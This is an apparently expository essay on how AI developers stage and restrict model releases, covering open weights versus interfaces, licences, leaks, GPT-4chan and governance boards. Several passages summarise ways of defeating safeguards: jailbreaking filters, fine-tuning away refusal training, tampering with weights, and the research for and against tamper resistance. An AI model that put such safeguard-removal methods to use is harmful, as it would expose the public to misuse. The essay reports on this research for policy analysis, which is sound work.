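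Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, though. To exploit the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview had to get round a limit on how much data it could send, which it did by splitting its attack across 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution. Some produced others, which Aisle did not test. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos could take over whole corporate networks in simulations if the networks were small and poorly defended.

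The head start was therefore probably short or non-existent for finding simpler flaws, and longer for turning flaws into complicated attacks. This supports restricting the model's ability to attack more than restricting its ability to inspect code. But these abilities overlap, because a defender often has to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw matters.

### From 50 organisations to the public

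On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It said then that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had begun selling the public a kind of model it had treated as too disruptive to release.

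Anthropic had moved from staging by users to staging by use, with two versions of one model.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use it | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with filters on dangerous subjects |
| 9 June | Existing Mythos Preview users | Mythos 5, the same model without the filters on hacking |
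| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting, in three tiers | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with looser filters |

When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. The filters also screen for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic set them to be cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless questions. It said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, so the week between the two announcements did not settle whether one was possible.

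The US government then interrupted the plan by suspending access to both models under its export controls. The suspension lasted twenty days, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Anthropic has continued to offer two versions since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair as the same underlying model, with Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and biologists.

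The arrangement makes delay less harmful, because most people can use nearly all of the model's abilities while only a few can use the most dangerous ones. But its safety depends on the filters. Anyone who gets past Fable's has roughly what Anthropic had limited to 200 organisations. Vetting is also slow compared with the need, since Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will require the most advanced tools. Some people also object to a single company choosing who gets them first.

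OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. On a test of simulated attacks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, though the two companies used different tasks. So Anthropic's prediction that rivals would catch up within a year looks about right. But defenders keep their head start until attackers can use such a model, and OpenAI was restricting access to its own.

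OpenAI has also held models back. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. In September, the company decided not to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

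### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic paused the next stage, the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had found its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause will last until the filters improve, and it has already delayed some launches.

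Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay, and some headlines merged the two. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Public access to new frontier models | Until the misuse filters improve |
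| Training delay | The start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days |

The release pause is a clear example of a stage that depends on a condition instead of a date. It also shows that Anthropic was willing to delay sales, although the announcement didn't hurt its share price. The company had gone public that month, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when trading opened. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but this evidence does not dispel the old suspicion that withholding a model is good publicity.

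Most critics focused on the other two measures, because a developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue, though he thought this figure slightly too low. He was more hopeful about waiting periods. Amodei had proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

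Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI will improve.

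Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind all three measures. Amodei wants Anthropic to compete at the front of the field and persuade other companies by example to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz replies that competing at the front also speeds up the other companies, and that even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

Amodei rejects a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that no company can slow development for that long by delaying its own releases.

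## Should outsiders get the weights, or only an interface?

A developer has to decide how quickly to widen access and also whether to give users the weights or only an interface, which the developer can restrict or close at any time.

### The argument for an interface

Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that people can read and copy, and with a suitable computer they can also run it to write essays or sort photographs. Researchers worried about misuse had mostly asked how much of the information to publish. Shevlane thought this approach could not work well, because publishing enough of a model to allow the good uses would also allow the bad ones.

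His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released in 2019. They feared that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. OpenAI's choice to publish the smallest version of GPT-2 first had a similar fault, since that version was worse at everything, not just disinformation.

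Under structured access, users can run a model through an interface but cannot download its weights. Laboratories that print DNA to order work in a similar way, because they can screen each order and customers never get the printer. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can vet its customers, which is easier than removing all medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls fail, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

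Both kinds of control work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody can recall weights once they are published. Shevlane also wanted interfaces to do more than answer questions. For example, a developer could fine-tune the model for a customer after checking the request, or run a researcher's program that examines the network's interior and return the results.

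One objection to offering only an interface is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He adds that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, so publishing can undermine collective decisions. Free tools also don't always help the less powerful most, since an employee can't use a worker-surveillance system on the boss.

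The last two points are good, but the first depends on rules that hardly existed in 2022. Without them, structured access in practice meant that the company decided who could use the model. Publishing the weights takes away the company's power to refuse users, though it doesn't give them a say in the company's decisions.

### The argument for giving out the weights

Researchers at Meta could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API, which limited their comparison of it with their own language model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that, when both models were given a few worked examples, Meta's scored 0.76 out of 1 at detecting hate speech and GPT-3 scored 0.35. The researchers suspected that the API included safety mechanisms that affected the result, but they could not check. They also could not reproduce GPT-3's published scores on another test.

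A company can also shut down its interface. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it, and OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers. Shevlane treats the power to withdraw a model as a safeguard, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs to repeat an experiment.

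Companies also neglect languages and groups that bring in little money. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) note in *BLOOM* that most large language models had been trained mainly on English. They argue that developers' design choices shape people's lives much as regulations do, but without public consultation. When their project began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate organisation outside China building large language models.

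Other benefits are commercial or practical. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people who worked on openness in AI. Their list of reasons for it, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), includes cheaper public procurement, freedom to change suppliers, the chance to process private data on one's own machines, and uses that nobody planned. The list is one-sided, since many participants came from organisations that build or promote open software, but most of these benefits are real and an interface can't easily provide them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) give AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as an example of how openness can help science.

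### Degrees of openness

Releasing the weights and offering only an interface are two of several options, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges on a scale with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a paper or selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Wider access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat program for trying the model | Midjourney, an image generator |
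| API | A connection on which they can build software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

The second level fits awkwardly with the rest because it describes timing rather than what people receive. The scale is still useful because it separates the weights from everything else. A researcher who has the weights but not the training data can study a model's behavior, but often can't find out where the model learned it.

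More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for developers to control. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly moved towards more closed releases since GPT-2, while the most open models came from groups founded to be open. She took concentration of power seriously, partly because large companies can punish employees who object and because Western companies deploy their systems worldwide. She also warned that limiting downloads to chosen people is unreliable, since the developer can't see whether they share the model.

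### Three releases in 2022

Between May and August 2022, three developers released large models in ways that tested these arguments.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | BigScience, a research collaboration | Stability AI and partners |
| Output | Text | Text | Images |
| Who could get the weights | Researchers whose requests Meta approved | Anyone | Anyone, after a short stage for researchers |
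| Main limit in the licence | No commercial use | 13 forbidden uses | A similar list of forbidden uses |
| Hardware needed | Several data-centre processors | Several data-centre processors | A recent home computer |

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3. Meta let anyone download versions with up to 66 billion parameters, and offered the largest to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It also published its engineers' logbook, which recorded at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. Developers usually leave such details out of their papers, so other teams could use the logbook to learn what such a project takes.

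Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. The likely cause was the many unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training data. They chose not to correct this because they wanted to copy GPT-3 so that others could study its problems, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Restricting such a model to researchers was a reasonable compromise, though Meta still decided who counted as a researcher.

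BLOOM came from a more public process, with more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registering to take part. BigScience trained the model for three and a half months on a French government supercomputer, using text in 46 human languages. It published the weights in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the weights take up about 352 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Under the release, a student in Nairobi has the same legal rights as a university with a computing centre, but would have a harder time running the model.

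Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the developers gave the model to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022. Somebody leaked the weights before the public release, and Stability AI published them itself on 22 August.

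### What people did with Stable Diffusion

Artists, hobbyists and companies adapted Stable Diffusion within weeks of its release. They trained it on new styles, built it into drawing software and cut the memory it needed. They didn't need Stability AI's permission. Few could have done the same with DALL-E 2, because OpenAI kept that model on its own computers.

Abuse began even sooner. The package included a classifier that blocked offensive images, but users could switch it off. ActuIA, a French news site, reported that users of the forum 4chan had used the leaked copy to make nude images of well-known people. DALL-E 2's filters blocked pictures of public figures altogether.

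People later used modified image models against private individuals, including schoolchildren. Some websites offered to "undress" the person in any photo a visitor uploaded. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of several such sites, and the complaint describes how they had adapted open models to do this.

Offenders also made sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. Forum members mostly discussed Stable Diffusion, which they could run at home without any company seeing their requests.

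Openness also helped expose part of the problem. Stable Diffusion was trained on data from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list offline and later published a cleaned version. Outsiders could not have checked DALL-E 2 in the same way, because OpenAI had not published its training data.

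Stable Diffusion's developers could not undo the release of its weights. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022, but many users stayed with the older versions. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people already had copies.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose judging open models by marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or older software. They found little evidence of added harm for several often-cited threats, such as disinformation and help with biological weapons. The added harm was clearer for sexual images made without consent. Photo-editing software had long made these possible, but open image models let people with no skill make them quickly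 and cheaply. By this standard, the case against publishing weights in 2022 was much stronger for Stable Diffusion than for OPT-175B or BLOOM, although researchers had worried more about language models.

### Licences that forbid uses

BigScience and Stability AI both relied on behavioural-use licences, which Contractor and colleagues had proposed as a complement to legislation. BLOOM's licence, published by BigScience (2022), has 13 forbidden uses. They fall roughly into these groups:

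- breaking the law or exploiting children
- spreading harmful falsehoods or private information, harassing people or impersonating them
- publishing text without making clear that a machine wrote it
- discriminating against people, exploiting their vulnerabilities or making fully automated decisions that damage their legal rights
- giving medical advice
- supplying information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum, such as predictions of who will commit a crime

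The last item would bar a court from using BLOOM the way American courts have used COMPAS. Anyone who passes on the model or offers it as an online service must include the same restrictions in their agreement with users. This duty also covers modified versions and new models trained to imitate BLOOM's output. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right has little practical effect because people can run the model on their own computers without any connection to BigScience.

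A list this broad will also restrict harmless work. In yjernite's discussion thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher complained that the rule on labelling machine-written text would affect the whole study of linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling the text as machine-written would soon give the hidden message away.

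Developers adopted the licences quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted the licences on Hugging Face in their 2024 study, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives a later count.

| Date | Models with behavioural-use licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
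| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last number is calculated from the share and the total of almost 650,000 licensed models. The researchers describe adoption as still growing, and the number did grow, but the share had halved. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5% of licensed models in 2025. About a million more models had no licence.

Some developers rejected the restrictions on principle. Under the long-standing definition of free software, users may run a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids some purposes doesn't qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a separate definition for AI in 2024 that keeps this freedom. It also requires training code and, where possible, training data. Few models meet this definition, and BLOOM does not, even though it is at the open end of Solaiman's scale.

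Licences that forbid certain uses also create practical problems. A programmer who combines ten components with ten lists of forbidden uses has to understand all ten lists, and a developer's idea of a bad use may differ from the public's. Supporters reply that without such licences, many researchers would not have published their models at all. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers, all of whom had chosen these licences, so their study can't show what other researchers would have done without them. The four were torn between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it would be used.

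### Can anyone enforce them?

According to Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms of use by early 2025. Some had suspended accounts, but a developer can do that only when people use the model through an interface. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using it to make sexual images, and the people who did so were an obvious test case, but its makers brought no claim. A public official brought the San Francisco suit over such images.

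The two scholars doubt that such a claim would succeed in the United States. A licence normally relies on copyright, because copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it. But weights are numbers that a training program computes, and courts may regard them as a functional procedure that copyright does not protect. In that case nobody would need permission to copy them.

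A developer could argue instead that users had agreed to a contract. But a contract binds only the people who accepted it, and someone who gets the weights from a file-sharing site has not. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. The victim of a fake image is not a party to the licence either, and would normally have to rely on other law.

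Breaches are also hard to prove. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting them were "severely lacking". Software can detect whether a company uses a certain model, but not whether the company uses it to mislead people. The researchers hope that watermarks and ways of identifying a model from its output will eventually help.

The licences may still influence people who intend to obey them. The Korean company SK Telecom tells staff in its *BigScience RAIL Guide* to apply the same restrictions to models derived from BLOOM and to consult its open-source office before building a service on such a model. A large company has a reputation and lawyers, so it may comply with terms that no court has tested, but a person making abusive images at home has much less reason to. Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislators to ban harmful uses directly. That seems sounder, since such a law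 also covers people who never saw the licence.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried controlled downloads again in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anybody download the weights.

Simple arithmetic shows why this was likely. If each of n recipients has a probability q of passing on the file, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

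1 − (1 − q)^n

With 1,000 recipients and a probability of 0.1% each, the chance is 63%. At 0.5% each, it is over 99%. Vetting can lower the probability for each recipient, but a developer that wants many researchers to study its model has to accept a large number of recipients.

The leak of LLaMA's weights mattered more because the model was efficient. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks, despite being less than a tenth of the size. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. For less than $600, a Stanford team with authorised access fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and produced a usable assistant called Alpaca.

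Meta sent copyright notices to have some copies removed, but others kept circulating. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company to warn of spam, fraud and harassment and to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. No one clearly traced any large harm to the leak, though such harm would be hard to trace. In July, five months after limiting access to researchers it had vetted, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially, with a list of forbidden uses.

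### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid this training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. Henderson and Lemley report that other researchers removed such safeguards by deleting just 3% of a model's weights.

Shevlane's warning about modification also applies to interfaces that give customers enough control. Researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and got a version of ChatGPT without its safeguards. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, though, OpenAI can inspect the training examples, close the account and repair the service.

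Several teams have tried to make models hard to misuse even when an attacker has the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards by retraining, and reported that it resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues replied in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat this defence and a similar one.

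Removing dangerous knowledge before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method also suits rare facts better than general skills. A developer can leave out papers on a particular virus, but can hardly remove the knowledge needed for hacking from a model meant to write good software.

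In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards, so before the release they did it themselves and fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Eric Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the result stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. This is the right test for an open-weight release, because the developer can't control which version people will use. But attackers may later find better methods than the developer did, and the weights will still be available to them.

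### Who can use published weights?

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Someone who can download a model still needs the computing power and technical skill to use it, and the model has to suit their needs, for instance by working in their language.

By one estimate, running Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, at its original precision and with the longest inputs required 12 specialised processors costing about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, required about $256,000 worth of processors. These figures exclude servers and electricity. At the quoted price of $16 per million tokens of output for a hosted copy of Llama, $300,000 would buy nearly 19 billion tokens. Most users of a large open-weight model therefore have good reason to use it through someone else's interface.

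Unlike a closed model, a model with published weights lets customers choose between competing hosts, and a hospital with private records can buy its own machines to run it. Smaller versions run on a single processor or even a laptop. But cost limits who benefits, and an easy interface can do more than published weights to make a model available to unskilled users, including malicious ones. Customers of the "undressing" websites, for example, did not have to download or modify anything. Those sites also had operators, whom the authorities could sue.

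By 2026 open-weight models were good enough for major commercial products. In March the programming company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to more than a million daily users without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the essay *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an independent developer discovered this within hours. Cursor admitted that it should have disclosed Kimi's role, and Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership, so no court had to interpret Kimi's licence.

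Kimi K2.5 uses a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. It has no list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek had such a list for its v3 model, but released R1 under the plain MIT licence in January 2025. Alibaba's main Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, another ordinary open-source licence, though OpenAI adds a short usage policy. Meta kept its restrictions for Llama, but the strongest open-weight models no longer come from Meta.

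Developers who release model weights have largely given up on controlling use through licences, and nobody has a reliable technical substitute. An interface can still keep a dangerous ability from most people, but only until a comparable model can be downloaded, which has recently taken months rather than years.

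## Who should decide on a release?

In nearly every case so far, the developer alone has decided who can use its model and on what terms. In May 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford called this a problem even if each developer's policy was sensible.

One reason was that a single careless release can harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each train a similar dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The other reason was that nobody knew how serious the risks were, and developers that didn't share what they learned would waste effort rediscovering the same harms.

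The Stanford group did not expect everyone to agree on one policy, but it wanted developers to discuss the same four questions.

| Question | Main choices |
|---|---|
| What to release? | A way to use an existing model (tests that the developer runs on request, an API, the weights) or the means to build one (a paper, code, training data, computing power) |
| To whom? | Trusted colleagues, then people who apply, then everyone |
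| When? | Once the model meets set conditions, such as a safety standard or enough time for analysis |
| How? | With continuing support, so that users can report faults publicly and hear about changes |

Developers can combine the choices, for example by letting outside researchers work with the weights on the developer's own computers, much as Shevlane had suggested.

### The review board

To answer these questions case by case, Liang and colleagues proposed a "foundation models review board" with members from universities, companies and civil society. They thought that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any might achieve little. It would deal only with access for outside researchers, not with products. A request would go through five steps:

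1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher sends two or three pages on the aims of the project, the access and computing power it needs, and any harm it might cause.
3. The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer. They judge its scientific merit, importance and ethical precautions, and can negotiate changes with the researcher.
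4. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request.
5. The developer decides. It can ignore the recommendation, but the public will know that it has.

The group hoped that norms would emerge from a series of such decisions, much as judges build up law from individual cases. It is easier to agree on whether one researcher should get a model's weights to study memorisation than on a policy for all models.

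A year earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a stronger body in a report that all four writers of the 2022 proposal contributed to. Their "staged release board" would be a neutral third party that chose who got early access to a model. They argued that a developer that chooses its own testers invites charges of favouritism, and that testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Under the 2022 version, the developer makes the final decision, so this fear would remain. The change probably made the board easier for companies to accept, but it also removed much of the protection for critics.

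Review also takes time, which matters when developers replace their models every few months. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues mentioned a quicker arrangement, in which a developer vets researchers once and then lets them use several models on the same terms.

The more serious weakness is that no developer had to take part. Suppose nine of ten developers join, and each one's chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model falls from 5% to 1%. The tenth is careless, stays out, and has a 30% chance of releasing it. The risk that at least one developer releases the model falls only from 56% to 36%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the one that stayed out. A voluntary board is therefore better at spreading good practice among careful developers than at stopping a reckless one.

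### Companies kept control of access

Nobody appears to have set up either board. The Stanford centre that published the 2022 proposal later promoted norms by other means, such as a transparency index. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI on publication norms since 2019, issued guidance on releasing models in 2023, but companies were free to ignore it.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined several leading developers' programmes for outside researchers. They found that the developers controlled who got access and could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business least. Inflection, for instance, recruited outside red teamers in bioengineering because it considered the field high-risk. OpenAI admitted that its testers for GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from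 the United States, Canada and Britain. Other researchers had the "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independently run programme, much as the Stanford group had proposed two years before.

Companies still controlled access to their models in September 2026. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied ten programmes that gave academics access to advanced models or computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, and six of the ten did not state how long access would last. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme requires outside researchers to reapply for further access, while OpenAI decides whether they may reapply. A researcher who has published work that embarrasses a company may therefore need that company's approval to continue.

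Outside review can also fail because requests go unanswered. Lavinda won 25 places for her research team in one such programme, but university policy required her to get approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking, she had received only an automatic ticket. One case can't show how common this is, but an independent board would need staff to answer requests.

A similar dispute arose in October 2026 over mathematical results from OpenAI's models. According to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026), an advisory group of mathematicians warned that a company may steer the field towards its own priorities by choosing who interprets its results. OpenAI let outside working groups reach their own conclusions, but acknowledged that its choice of the first organisers influenced who got early access.

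### GPT-4chan

Less than three weeks after the Stanford group published its proposal, one researcher's release tested what a community could do without a board. Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, had created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots running the model posted 30,000 messages over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts in that section. Kilcher did not tell the forum's users that they were talking to software. On 3 June he revealed the experiment in a video and released the model's weights on Hugging Face.

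Hugging Face at first kept the model online. KCramer had opened a public discussion with *Decision to Post*, and in it the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he would have tried to discourage the bot experiment. But the company thought the model could help researchers study hate speech and the weaknesses of existing benchmarks. It had required clear warnings and switched off the online demo. Earlier in the discussion, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, had asked for controls like those in medicine, where researchers often share sensitive data only with registered applicants who describe their project.

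On 7 June Hugging Face hurriedly added a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards disabled downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

Kilcher challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that other free models could not also cause. The Gradient replied that the lack of documented harm after a few days proved little, and that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves a malicious person work. Both points are sound, but the second depends on how much work the model saves. Anyone with Kilcher's skills could have repeated the training with the same public data.

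On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who both helped write the review board proposal, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. *Automated Trolling* (Vee 2022) notes that it had 360 signatures by 5 July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but saw none for deploying it on a forum. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised them for attacking a single independent researcher.

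The signatories showed that people from rival companies and universities could agree about a flagrant case. But their statement appeared two weeks after Hugging Face restricted the model, too late to affect the copies people had already downloaded. Only Hugging Face, as the host, could limit access, and it had to invent a procedure while people were downloading the file. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later said that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had better controls.

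Vee points out that Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics committee had authority over him. She doubts that there is a single "AI community" that can set rules for everyone who can get free models and data. Public criticism works best on people who need the critics' respect, funding or jobs. The Stanford board would have had the same difficulty, since Kilcher could have stayed away from it.

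### Outsiders in the boardroom

Large companies are easier to influence than lone researchers because they have directors, investors and legal duties. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that a company could let an oversight body criticise it publicly for ignoring the body's recommendations, and could elect directors to represent civil society or universities. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) applies the idea of oversight to releases. An ethics board could write a company's rules for staged release, or review each model as a university committee reviews experiments on people. The board's usefulness would depend on its members' expertise and resources, and on whether its decisions were binding.

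Anthropic, where Ganguli and colleagues worked, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. This gives them influence over who runs Anthropic, but they do not vote on whether to release a particular model. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

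OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control when OpenAI set up a commercial company in 2019. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't sustain the decision against the staff and the main investor. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that management had not consulted the board about releasing ChatGPT and that the board learned of the release from Twitter.

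OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the commercial company and appoints its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to halt a release. This is closer than Anthropic's Trust to what Ganguli and colleagues wanted, because the committee has power over individual models. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

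### Promises tied to test results

A company can also limit its own discretion by announcing in advance which test results would delay a release. Most leading developers have published such rules, usually called safety frameworks. The company chooses a warning level for a dangerous ability and states which safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. For example, if tests show that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company might have to show that its filters withstand attacks by experts. If it can't, it should stop development or hold back the release.

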